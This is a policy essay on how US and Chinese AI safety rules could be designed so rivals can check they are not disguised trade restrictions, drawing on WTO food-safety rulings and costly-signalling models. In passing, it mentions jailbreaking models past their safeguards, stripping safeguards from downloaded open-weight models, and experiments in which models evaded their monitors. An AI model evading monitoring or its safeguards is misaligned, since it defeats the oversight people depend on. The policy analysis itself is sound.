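# Designing AI safety measures that rivals can verify are not disguised competitive restrictions

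## Why rivals suspect safety rules and what could reassure them

AI safety rules are government limits on how companies build, test, release or export AI systems, intended to reduce the harm those systems might do. A rule may require tests before a product goes on sale, cap the computing power used in training, or ban a product outright. Such rules also affect who is ahead, because a developer that must wait for a test loses time to one that need not. So when a government proposes a safety rule that would affect a rival country's developers, the rival has to consider whether it is a *disguised restriction*, a rule presented as protection whose design shows that it serves to hold back a competitor. Importing countries have long defended bans on foreign meat and fruit as health measures, and exporters have long called the same bans protectionism. In AI, the current case is the United States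 and China, which spent 2026 opening talks on AI safety while competing hard for the lead.

### The talks of 2026

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a think-tank study of which agencies could run new talks, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

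Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington issued no parallel statement, as Asia Society noted. The Chinese readout of the leaders' talks, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI. Press coverage used the phrase "standard guardrails", but The Next Web pointed out that the governments had not agreed on the record what the guardrails would cover, and that the meeting had produced no schedule, working group or signed text. The trade track offered no other place to raise the question, since the summit's new Board of Trade appears to deal in "non-sensitive goods", which, as the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, observed, excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls.

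Something firmer came in September, when both governments published lists of results after Xi's state visit to Washington. The AI items on the two lists nearly match. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as excerpted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two items but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted the same day that it was unclear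 what would count as an incident and what notifications each side would owe the other. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the result more generously than China's list does, saying the two leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI jointly (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Trump spoke against hurrying into further guardrails, saying he wanted to keep America's lead.

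Before the next US-China meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese readout, as reported in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), has a looser pledge of more cooperation on AI and drug controls. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).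 In a television interview afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

The only measures both governments have put in writing are a forum and a phone line. Neither September text obliges a developer in either country to do anything. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from news coverage, and rivals cannot verify compliance with it.

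### What each side accuses the other of

China's Commerce Ministry has responded to successive rounds of US chip export controls by accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security to disguise ordinary economic rivalry. Three days before the leaders' November summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, and the ministry threatened countermeasures.

One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, described a fear in Beijing that US firms will build very capable cyber tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. The fear has some basis. In 2026, US officials used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, on the ground that adversaries might "jailbreak" it,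 meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. An American official can see that order as a precaution, while Beijing can also see it as withholding a powerful tool.

The American charge that Chinese models are unsafe lies behind the US order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said that they were being used in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for US labs to keep their technological lead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, another Reuters report). He may well be right about the attacks. But if the remedy for an unsafe Chinese model is an American lead, then every measure that preserves the lead counts as a safety measure, and Beijing cannot tell whether a given measure is meant for safety or for competitive advantage.

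Chinese proposals raise the same doubt. Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Global limits on the most advanced systems would most constrain whichever country has them. A sceptic in Washington can fairly wonder whether Beijing wants such limits for safety or to reduce its disadvantage, especially since the DigiChina contributor expected Beijing to pursue guardrails and faster innovation at the same time.

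### Three questions, one of them unanswerable

When a rival proposes an AI safety rule, a government wants to know whether the rule is fair in both wording and effect, whether the rival chose it for the sake of safety, and whether the rival obeys it.

A safety rule can be fair in its terms, its motive or its enforcement without being fair in all three. Suppose Washington, out of real alarm about cyberattacks, proposes testing every new model, American or Chinese, for hacking ability. The rule is fair and the motive is good, but if US officials then let their own companies skip the test, China has lost time and gotten nothing in return. A rule could also have identical wording for both sides and be obeyed by both, even though one side proposed it only because it knew the other would find it harder to meet.

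Text and statistics can show whether a rule is fair, and inspection can show whether a party obeys it, but motive is harder to establish because a protectionist government will give the same speeches as a sincere one. A measure may also have no single motive, since one official may back it out of fear of cyberattacks while a colleague backs it to please domestic chipmakers. In November 2026, Bessent had to play down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that officials in Beijing saw divisions inside the administration as a driver of the latest curbs.

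Trade judges faced the problem of telling safety rules from disguised trade restrictions decades ago. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, administers the trade agreements that bind its more than 160 member governments, including China and the United States. One of these, the SPS Agreement of 1994, governs food safety and animal and plant health measures and explicitly forbids disguised restrictions on trade. A government that thinks another has broken the rules must first ask for consultations. If talks fail, it can demand a panel, normally three people, who hear evidence and write a report. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, of whom three hear each case. A report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A government that loses and does not change its measure may face trade retaliation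 authorised by the WTO. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases because the United States refused to approve new appointments, so a losing government can now stall a case by appealing. The earlier rulings remain the largest body of reasoning on how to tell genuine health and safety measures from protectionism.

One of the first World Trade Organization disputes, a 1996 case over Japanese liquor taxes, raised the question of motive directly. Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made mostly by its own distillers, at much lower rates than whisky or vodka. The law classified drinks by type and named no country. The Appellate Body held that a panel need not examine legislators' reasons for passing such a law. It wrote that protection can usually be discerned from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure", and that the size of a tax gap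 may itself be evidence.

Nuclear inspections work in a similar way. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and no instrument can detect which one a government intends. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the nuclear material and compare it with what the government declared. Rivals have some hope of settling a dispute over whether plutonium is missing.

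Drafters of AI safety rules should work on design and conduct that rivals can examine, instead of trying to prove good intentions. The question of whether a rule was chosen for safety then becomes whether it addresses a real risk and whether it restricts more than that risk requires.

### Neutral in wording, neutral in effect

Fairness also needs a more precise definition, because a rule can treat two countries identically on paper and still change which one is ahead. Both governments already claim to want fairness. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) puts the relationship on "the basis of fairness and reciprocity", and China's September list uses nearly the same words.

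An *origin-neutral* rule is worded to apply equally to developers of any nationality. A *capability-neutral* rule leaves rivals' relative AI strength roughly unchanged. Suppose Country A has enough chips to train a model with 10^27 operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to measure training computation), while Country B can manage only 10^26. A ban on all training runs above 10^26 operations would be origin-neutral, because its text mentions no nationality. But it would be far from capability-neutral. A would have to cut its largest possible run by 90% and B would give up nothing, so A would lose its tenfold lead in training computation.

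The same wording can have the opposite effect depending on when the treaty is signed. Suppose A finishes its 10^27 model the week before signing, and the ban covers only new runs. A now owns a model that B may never match. A can say the ban is capability-neutral because the ratio is still ten to one, as it was on the day of signing. B, which expected to have the chips within two years, will say that the treaty has locked it into second place. Both descriptions are correct but use different baselines, so a drafter who promises capability neutrality also has to name the baseline.

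A rule can burden one side more than the other and still be fair. *Discrimination in effect* occurs when a rule is neutral in wording but its burden falls mostly on one side, and the risk doesn't justify the difference. A's heavier burden is justified if dangerous abilities appear only above 10^26 operations. But if they appear at 10^25, the threshold sits just above B's ceiling without justification, and A has a real complaint.

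### What a proposer can do about its motives

A government cannot show its motives, but it can do something that a sincere government would do and an insincere one would avoid because it would lose too much. Political scientists call such an act a *costly signal*.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can *sink costs* by spending something up front that can't be recovered, as when a state mobilises troops. Or a leader can *tie hands* by making the commitment harmful to break later, for example with a public promise that voters will punish the leader for dropping. Fearon was writing about threats, but Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applied the same logic to reassurance, mainly using the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut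 its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, the gesture was reassuring because a government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted those troops. For AI, a government might sink costs by holding back its own companies' models for testing before it asks a rival to do the same. It might tie its hands by writing that duty into domestic law, with penalties.

A simple model shows when a safety rule can reassure a rival. Suppose a government is either sincere or protectionist, and its rival does not know which. A sincere government values the reduction in risk from a safety rule at 10, while a protectionist one values it at 2. A rule that binds only the rival gives either type a further 5 in competitive advantage. A rule that binds both sides gives no such advantage and lowers the proposer's payoff by 6 through delay and lost sales. Each type proposes a rule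 if its total payoff is above zero.

| Proposed rule | Sincere government | Protectionist government | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds only the rival | 10 + 5 = 15, proposes | 2 + 5 = 7, proposes | Nothing |
| Binds both, costs the proposer 6 | 10 − 6 = 4, proposes | 2 − 6 = −4, stays silent | The proposer is sincere |
| Binds both, costs the proposer 1 | 10 − 1 = 9, proposes | 2 − 1 = 1, proposes | Nothing |

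If the rival initially thinks the two types are equally likely, it will still think so after seeing the one-sided rule proposed, because both types would propose it. The two-sided rule at a cost of 6 makes the rival certain which type it faces.

The bottom row describes a front-runner, a government whose companies already run the required tests or are so far ahead that a month's delay would not threaten their lead. The rule binds both sides and may be fair, but rivals can't infer the government's motive from the offer, because a protectionist government would make it too. The offer signals sincerity only when its cost is between 2 and 10. Above 10, even a sincere government makes no offer, so a rival that insists on a very painful gesture may get none and wrongly conclude that the government is insincere.

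The numbers leave out the benefit of being trusted. Suppose a rival that believes the proposer is sincere will relax its own restrictions in return, and that this is worth 5 to the proposer. The protectionist government's total for the middle row becomes 2 − 6 + 5 = 1, so it now proposes the rule as well. The larger the benefit of seeming sincere, the larger the loss a rule must impose on its proposer to show sincerity. The model also assumes that the proposer follows the rule. A government that signs a two-sided rule and quietly exempts its own companies avoids the loss of 6, so whether its choice is evidence of a safety motive depends on whether it obeys the rule.

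The results of 2026 reveal little about either government's motives, because a government seeking safety and one seeking advantage would both agree to an exchange of views and an incident channel. The pledge about humans in military decisions may be valuable, but if neither army planned to let AI launch a major operation on its own, neither gave up much by making it, and each learned little about the other. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is more informative. It suggests he thinks binding American labs to safety rules would be a large sacrifice, so Beijing would find it hard to dismiss a US offer to do so that gave China some way to check.

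## Showing that the rule answers a real risk and goes no further than needed

Before 1995, a government could usually defend a health standard under trade law by applying it equally to domestic and imported goods. Steve Charnovitz noted in *The Supervision of Health and Biosafety Regulation by World Trade Rules* that it did not matter how flimsy the reason for the standard was. Denise Prévost (2003) explained in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a United Nations training text, that the negotiators of the SPS Agreement realised a rule could treat everyone alike and still shield local producers from competition. The negotiators therefore required governments to justify the rule itself.

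An AI rule may need the same kind of justification. A ban on *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would apply to models from every country but would fall hardest on whichever country's companies publish the most of them. The ban might still be wise, because people who download such a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. A rival needs to know how much danger publication adds, and whether a milder measure would deal with it.

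### Free to choose, obliged to explain

Under the SPS Agreement, reprinted in *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements* from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, each government chooses its own *level of protection*, meaning the amount of risk it will accept. Trading partners cannot make a cautious country accept more plant disease, but they can ask whether its measures are related to the disease. Under Article 2.2, a government may apply a measure only as far as necessary to protect health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.1 requires the government to base the measure on an assessment of the risks.

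The first dispute under these articles, *EC–Hormones*, settled how good the assessment has to be. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of today's EU, had barred farmers from using six growth hormones on cattle, and in 1989 it also banned imports of meat produced with them. It feared the hormones might cause cancer. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in January 1998.

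Much of the ruling gives regulators leeway. The judges required a "rational relationship" between the measure and the risk assessment, meaning that the assessment must reasonably support the measure. They set no minimum size for the risk. A government could use another country's assessment, and it could rely on a minority of scientists if they were qualified and had investigated the question, especially when lives were at stake. It could also consider dangers that arise from how people behave outside the laboratory. But it could not rely on the theoretical doubt that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely harmless.

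The EC still lost, partly because several of the reports it submitted had concluded that the hormones were safe when used to promote growth. The studies that found a danger showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated the risk from that meat at between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied the residues himself. The EC also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The judges agreed that misuse could count, but found that the EC had never assessed it. They threw out a separate finding that the EC had treated similar risks inconsistently, so the ban failed only for lack of evidence.

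An AI rule could fail in the same way. Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, while others find the idea far-fetched. By the reasoning in *EC–Hormones*, a government may act on the pessimists' view if those researchers have studied the problem, but it still needs evidence about the thing it wants to restrict. Evidence that AI helps hackers would not justify a ban on open-weight models, because models available only through a company's website may help hackers too. A Chinese proposal to cap the largest training runs would need evidence that danger rises with computation beyond the cap. Beijing can answer Bessent's charge that Chinese models are dangerous by asking what attackers get from them that they couldn't get from American ones.

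The United States and Canada won their WTO case against the EC's ban on hormone-treated meat, but the ban stayed in place. An arbitrator gave the EC fifteen months to comply. When it did not, the two countries retaliated in 1999 with 100% duties on European goods worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. The EU commissioned new research and in 2003 adopted a new directive, relying on an assessment that one of the six hormones, oestradiol-17β, should count as a carcinogen. The ban was still in force a quarter of a century after the ruling. If the EU could keep its ban that long despite a treaty, a court and sanctions, a rival that has none of these to use has good reason to want an end date in the rule itself.

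### From the product to the harm

In *Japan–Apples* (2003), everybody agreed that fire blight, a bacterial infection of apple and pear trees, was a real disease. Infected plants exude an ooze that wind, rain, insects and birds carry to open flowers. The disease was present in American orchards but not in Japan. From 1994, Japan required three orchard inspections a year, refused apples from any orchard with fire blight in it or within 500 metres of it, and required a chlorine treatment after harvest.

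The United States wanted to ship mature, symptomless apples to Japan. USTR's *U.S. First Written Submission*, a later filing by the US trade representative's office, summarises the WTO rulings. They found that the evidence did not establish that such apples would be infected or would carry bacteria able to transmit fire blight, or that apple fruit of any kind had introduced the disease into a country free of it. The panel considered Japan's requirements clearly disproportionate to such a small risk. Japan lost on all six of its legal claims on appeal, according to Just Food's *Japan loses US apples row at WTO*.

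Japan's own risk assessment had two weaknesses that drafters of AI rules could easily repeat. Japan assessed fruit together with other possible carriers, such as nursery plants, even though its rule was about fruit. It also examined only the restrictions it already had, although the treaty defines risk assessment as covering the measures that a government *might* apply. A government would make both mistakes if it assessed AI in general instead of the systems it wants to restrict, and considered only the ban it had already drafted.

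Australia's assessment of New Zealand apples was much more detailed. Australia had banned the fruit since 1921, also because of fire blight, and in 1999 it began a formal risk analysis that took until November 2006. The analysts split the path from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian outbreak into eight importation steps, followed by exposure, establishment and spread, and estimated the likelihood of each. A WTO panel found that the evidence did not sufficiently support the estimates for four of the eight importation steps.

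The panel also objected to the analysts' definition of a "negligible" event as one with a probability between zero and one in a million. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is one in two million, so 100 million apples would produce 50 "negligible" events. Assessors of a chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of questions could overstate a risk in the same way, or understate it by rounding a tiny rate down to zero.

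The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia* (2010) rejected Australia's argument that a panel should check only whether each intermediate estimate fell within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. Panels should defer to the assessor's choice of respectable science, because trade lawyers are poorly placed to redo the science. But panels should look closely at the reasoning from the science to the conclusion, including the steps in between. Assessors may use expert judgement where data are thin, as long as they document how they reached it.

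For the ban on open-weight models, a published risk assessment could begin with one specific harm, such as an unskilled person using a downloaded model to shut down a water plant. It would then set out the steps required. Someone has to want to do it, get past the model's safeguards, obtain instructions that work, and find a plant with the right weakness. For each step, the assessors would give an estimate, cite the tests or incidents behind it, and clearly label any figure that is a judgement. They would repeat the calculation for closed models, since the difference is the risk added by releasing the weights. They would also include the views of qualified researchers who disagree and the results expected under several possible rules. They would have to withhold the test material that would help attackers, but could still publish the success rates and the method.

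### Proving that a milder rule would do

A rule can answer a real risk and still be far stricter than it needs to be. Under Article 5.6, a measure must be no more trade-restrictive than required to achieve the regulating government's chosen level of protection. A complaining government must propose an alternative and show that it is reasonably available, achieves that level of protection, and is significantly less trade-restrictive. If it fails to show even one of these, the original measure stands.

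This only works if the defending government has stated its level of protection. Australia described its own as "aimed at reducing risk to a very low level, but not to zero". The Appellate Body accepted a level stated in words but said that a government may not state it so vaguely that nobody can test its measures against it.

Suppose a government declares it will accept at most one serious AI-assisted attack a year on its power and water systems. It expects 20 a year if companies publish models freely, so it proposes banning this. Its rival expects 5, which is still above the limit.

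| Measure | Share of attacks prevented | Attacks a year if the proposer is right (20) | Attacks a year if the rival is right (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the model's licence | 25% | 15 | 3.75 |
| Test for hacking ability, withhold models that fail | 96% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ban on open-weight models | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The test would let through some attacks that the ban would stop, but it still meets the government's declared level of one attack a year. The ban is therefore stricter than the government's own standard requires. If the government had declared a level of zero, the test would not be enough, but the government would then have to explain why it tolerates risks of the same size elsewhere.

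In *Australia–Apples*, New Zealand proposed two milder rules. Australia would import only mature, symptomless apples to guard against fire blight, and it would inspect 600 apples from each shipment for the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly, and fumigate if it found any. The panel found that Australia had exaggerated both risks, and reasoned that the milder rules *might* therefore be good enough. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because New Zealand had to show that its alternatives *would* achieve Australia's level of protection, and casting doubt on Australia's estimates was not enough. In the table, for example, a rival who proves that the true figure is 5 attacks has shown that the proposer exaggerated, but a licence warning would still leave 3.75 attacks, well over the limit.

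The judges then tried to settle the question themselves but could not, because the panel had quoted plenty of expert testimony and made few firm findings. For instance, it said midges would "probably almost never" spread from discarded apples, and the judges could not tell what probability that meant. So Australia lost because its risk assessment was poor, and nobody ruled on whether New Zealand's alternatives were good enough.

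The midge inspections show what better evidence might look like. One of Australia's options required inspectors to examine 3,000 apples from each shipment, five times New Zealand's figure of 600. If one apple in 1,000 carried a live midge, a random sample of 600 would include at least one of them about 45% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 about 95% of the time. If one apple in 200 carried a midge, 600 would be enough for 95%. Whether the smaller sample is enough therefore depends on the infestation rate Australia will accept, and "very low" is not a specific rate. The same arithmetic applies to testing an AI model. If a model gives working attack instructions once in 1,000 tries, 600 independent tries will probably miss it. A rival who wants a shorter test should say what failure rate it would catch, and the proposer should already have said what rate it will accept.

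*Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis, 2011) reported that many Australian officials had privately admitted the ban was unjustified, but that pressure from the domestic industry meant they needed an outside ruling to change it. Australia issued new import rules in August 2011. New Zealand accepted them for the time being but complained that they were still excessive.

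Charnovitz pointed out that a country could abolish all its food safety laws without breaking the SPS Agreement. The agreement restricts only excessive regulation. Its tests, applied to AI, will catch a ban that goes too far, but drafters will need another provision to stop a government from leaving its own companies unregulated.

### Common standards and different methods

Article 3 gives governments a reason to use international standards, which for food come mainly from the Codex Alimentarius, set by a UN-backed commission. A measure that conforms to such a standard is presumed lawful, although a complainant can try to rebut the presumption. A government that adopts only part of the standard loses the presumption, but a complainant must still make the initial case against the measure. A government may also aim for more protection than the standard gives if a risk assessment supports this.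 In *EC–Hormones*, the WTO Appellate Body corrected a panel that had failed to distinguish these options and so turned voluntary standards into binding ones.

No international body has yet agreed on limits to AI models' capabilities that governments could adopt in this way. If Washington and Beijing agreed on even a few tests, either could gain the presumption by using them unchanged, and would have to give reasons for anything stricter.

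*Equivalence*, under Article 4, means accepting another country's different method when it gives the same protection. The exporting country must demonstrate this objectively and give the importing country reasonable access for inspection and testing. Suppose an AI rule required developers to have models tested for hacking ability at an American government laboratory. An equivalence clause would let a Chinese laboratory do the testing with different tasks, if both laboratories had tried their methods on the same set of models and caught the same dangerous ones. It might also allow developers to remove hacking material from the training data instead, as long as testers could not restore the ability with a modest amount of extra training. A filter on the company's website would not qualify as protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.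 A certificate from either government would also not qualify if the other had no way to check it.

The clause should also set a deadline for answering requests. Otherwise a government could promise to recognise other methods and never finish considering them.

### When the evidence is thin

This standard of proof may seem unsuited to AI. Scientists had studied fire blight for decades before the WTO cases, but the worst harms people fear from AI haven't happened, so there is no record of them to analyse. A new model may also appear before assessors have finished with the old one. If every precaution had to meet this standard, the less cautious government could block them all until it was too late.

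Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government adopt a measure provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment. The government must base the measure on the relevant information available, seek the information needed for a fuller assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Under the Appellate Body's reading, a measure loses the article's protection if it fails any of these four conditions, including the insufficiency of the evidence.

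*Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Andrew Lang, 2008) describes how Japan tried to use that article to defend a rule on fruit imports. The rule required exporters to test quarantine treatments against the codling moth separately for each variety of fruit, even after the treatment had worked on another variety. When the United States complained, Japan argued as a fallback that the rule, by then in force for 48 years, was provisional. The judges ruled against Japan because it had neither sought the missing evidence nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time.

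Article 5.7 is also narrow, because the judges in *Japan–Apples* held that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Scientists can have enough evidence to assess a risk and still be uncertain about the answer. Anyone drafting an AI safety rule should therefore check whether the exception fits each risk before claiming it. Testers can already measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, so a rule about hacking should come with a full assessment. A rule against models escaping human control has a better claim to provisional status, though its drafters would still need some evidence, such as experiments in which models evaded their monitors.

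A provisional AI rule could run for twelve months, list the questions its sponsors can't yet answer, name the laboratories that will work on them, and lapse unless the government publishes the results with a new assessment. Lang, however, argued that a government's failure to do the research should count as a separate breach, remedied by making it do the research while the safety measure stays in place. People shouldn't lose protection from a real danger because officials missed a deadline, but Lang's solution needs a court that can order the research, and no such court exists for AI. Without one, a rival has reason to insist on automatic expiry, perhaps with a single short extension during which the rule binds only the proposer's own companies. The extension would leave the rival's models unregulated for a few months, but the government responsible for the delay would also suffer from it.

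Lang also worried that new science can make an old assessment inadequate, and that the case law might not let a government return to provisional measures once it has completed an assessment. For AI this could happen with every new generation of models. A drafter could allow a fresh provisional period when a model shows an ability that the last assessment did not cover, provided the government publishes the test result and limits the new period to that ability. In 1999 New Zealand asked Australia to reconsider admitting its apples, and the first shipments came in 2011. If an AI review took that long, the models it covered would be obsolete by the time it ended.

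## Treating similar risks alike

A government can have a sound risk assessment for a rule and still be using the rule to hold back a competitor, if it acts on the risk only when the competitor creates it. Trade negotiators first tried to address this in the Standards Code, a 1970s agreement that barred governments from adopting technical rules with a view to creating obstacles to trade. But such intent is hard to prove, as *Hormonal Imbalance?* (Sandford 1999), a law article on the first SPS dispute, points out. Under the SPS Agreement, a complainant can examine how the same government treats other products that carry the same danger, which is easier to observe.

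### What Articles 5.5 and 2.3 forbid

Article 5.5 deals with governments whose caution varies from one risk to another. WTO judges apply it in three steps, and a complainant has to prove all of them:

1. The government accepts different amounts of risk in situations that are comparable.
2. The difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. The difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

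The last step matters because governments are inconsistent for many innocent reasons. A health ministry may ban a food additive that carries a tiny cancer risk while cigarettes remain on sale. Article 5.5 partly allows for this by requiring the committee that writes its guidelines to consider the special character of risks that people take voluntarily.

Article 2.3 forbids a government to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, including its own, where identical or similar conditions prevail. It also forbids applying a health measure in a way that amounts to a disguised restriction. If Australia guards against a disease in salmon but not in herring, an exporter can complain under Article 5.5. If it guards against the disease in Canadian salmon but not in Australian salmon, although the disease is equally common in both countries, the complaint falls under Article 2.3.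 A breach of Article 5.5 implies a breach of Article 2.3, but a government can breach Article 2.3 in other ways too.

### Salmon, bait and aquarium fish

Australia did not restrict imports of salmon products until 1975, when it banned dead salmon and trout from every country unless exporters had treated the fish to prevent disease. From 1988 the mildest treatment it accepted was seven hours at 35°C, so exporters could not sell fresh, chilled or frozen salmon there. According to the WTO panel that later heard the case, the ban originally served mainly to protect trout for recreational fishing. But Australian farms sold their first salmon, about 20 tons, in 1986–87, and by 1994–95 they were producing around 6,192 tons a year.

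Canada complained in 1995. Australia answered that Canadian salmon might carry any of 24 fish diseases, which could get into its waterways through discarded waste, for example. Canada then pointed to the fish that Australia let in, including uncooked herring, cod and haddock for people to eat, whole frozen herring for bait, and live ornamental fish for aquariums. All were known to carry some of the same diseases. Australia even cited two viruses that scientists had never found in ocean-caught Pacific salmon, while letting in other fish known to carry them.

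Australia argued that two imports were comparable only if both the diseases and the consequences of an outbreak were the same. The judges held that either similarity was enough, and that the imports needed to share only one disease. The panel explained that a government could otherwise escape Article 5.5 by listing so many diseases that no other product carried them all. An AI regulator could try the same thing by objecting to a foreign model's combination of hacking ability, political bias and data collection, then noting that no domestic model raises all three concerns.

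The panel had the most evidence on bait and aquarium fish, and that evidence suggested they were at least as dangerous as salmon. Anglers put bait straight into the water, and live fish have not been gutted, frozen or cooked. Salmon bought for dinner would reach a river only by an unlikely accident. Consultants Australia had hired to review its policy had called the distinction between salmon and other fish arbitrary and said it "should be repudiated". Australia replied that the consultants' reports were not government policy, and that one of them had also found restrictions on salmon reasonable.

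Australia also argued that it could not yet restrict bait and aquarium fish, because the SPS Agreement requires a risk assessment first and it had not done one. The panel was not convinced. By letting the fish in, Australia had already accepted a level of risk, and Article 5.7 would have allowed provisional limits where the science was insufficient. The panel needed only enough evidence to presume which fish was riskier, not scientific certainty, and Australia then had a chance to rebut that presumption. By the same reasoning, a government that bans a rival's models can't justify leaving its own companies' models unrestricted by saying that it hasn't tested them yet.

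All this established an unjustified difference. To decide whether it was also a disguised restriction, the WTO Appellate Body accepted five pieces of evidence in October 1998:

- The difference in treatment was arbitrary. The judges counted this as a warning and did not treat it as proof.
- The difference was large. Australia kept one product out completely and admitted the others, often without controls.
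- Australia had no proper risk assessment. Its 1996 report discussed the diseases without properly evaluating how likely they were to arrive, or how well each policy option would reduce the overall risk. The judges called this "a strong indication" that a measure is not really about health.
- A 1995 draft of that report had recommended admitting ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions, but the final version recommended keeping the ban. The panel thought that pressure from the Australian salmon industry might explain the reversal.
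- The panel doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon inside the country as strictly as it controlled imports. It had not established the facts, so the Appellate Body gave these doubts little weight.

The Appellate Body struck out a sixth item, that Australia discriminated between salmon and other fish, because it repeated the arbitrary difference already counted.

Each piece of evidence has a possible innocent explanation. Officials change their minds between drafts, and an agency can write a bad report without any help from industry. It is less likely that all the innocent explanations are true at once. The judges did no arithmetic, but suppose that one ban in ten is a disguised restriction, and that the first four signals are each three times as common among disguised bans as among honest ones. A single signal raises the probability of disguise from 10% to 25%, and all four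 raise it to 90%. If weak internal controls are one and a half times as common among disguised bans, adding them gives 93%. Counting the struck-out item as another full signal would give 98%, although it adds no new information. The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, but the arbitrariness and the size of a difference clearly overlap, so the true combined probabilities would be lower.

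Australia lifted the ban on 19 July 1999, when it also published new import rules for salmon and adopted new policies for other marine fish and live ornamental fish. *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* (Taylor, 2000) recounts that Canada challenged the salmon rules, but a panel accepted all but one provision. Article 5.5 lets a government either loosen the strict rule or tighten the lax one. This flexibility is attractive for AI safety because a rival's complaint about double standards could lead to better controls on domestic companies.

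### An unjustified difference with no disguise

*EC–Hormones*, decided nine months before the salmon case, reached the opposite result on the last step. The EC banned growth hormones but allowed carbadox and olaquindox, two antibacterial drugs that farmers put in feed to make piglets grow faster. Carbadox, like the hormones, was suspected of causing cancer. The Appellate Body agreed with the United States and Canada that the EC had no good reason to treat the drugs and the hormones differently.

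It rejected two other comparisons. The EC did not have to treat hormones that farmers add to cattle in the same way as hormones that occur naturally in meat and milk. The EC could also let vets use hormones to treat illness or manage breeding, because this use was occasional and supervised.

The panel had inferred a disguised restriction largely from how big the remaining difference was and how poorly the EC had explained it. The Appellate Body reversed this finding after looking at the history of the ban, which included studies linking hormones to cancer, scandals over black-market veterinary drugs, and consumer anxiety about meat. Differing national rules on hormones had also obstructed trade among European countries. The ban bound European farmers as well as foreign ones, and the judges refused to infer that the ban's real aim was to keep out North American beef.

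Sandford thought the Appellate Body had gone too far towards letting governments restrict trade. The two rulings are also hard to reconcile, because the lack of an adequate risk assessment was a strong indication of a disguised trade restriction in the salmon case, yet the EC had no adequate assessment for its hormone ban either. The best explanation is that the EC could show documented public worry and a burden on its own producers, while Australia had a draft report recommending the opposite of what it did. A missing risk assessment is weaker evidence of protectionism when a government has imposed the same burden on its own industry.

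### Identical test results, different conditions

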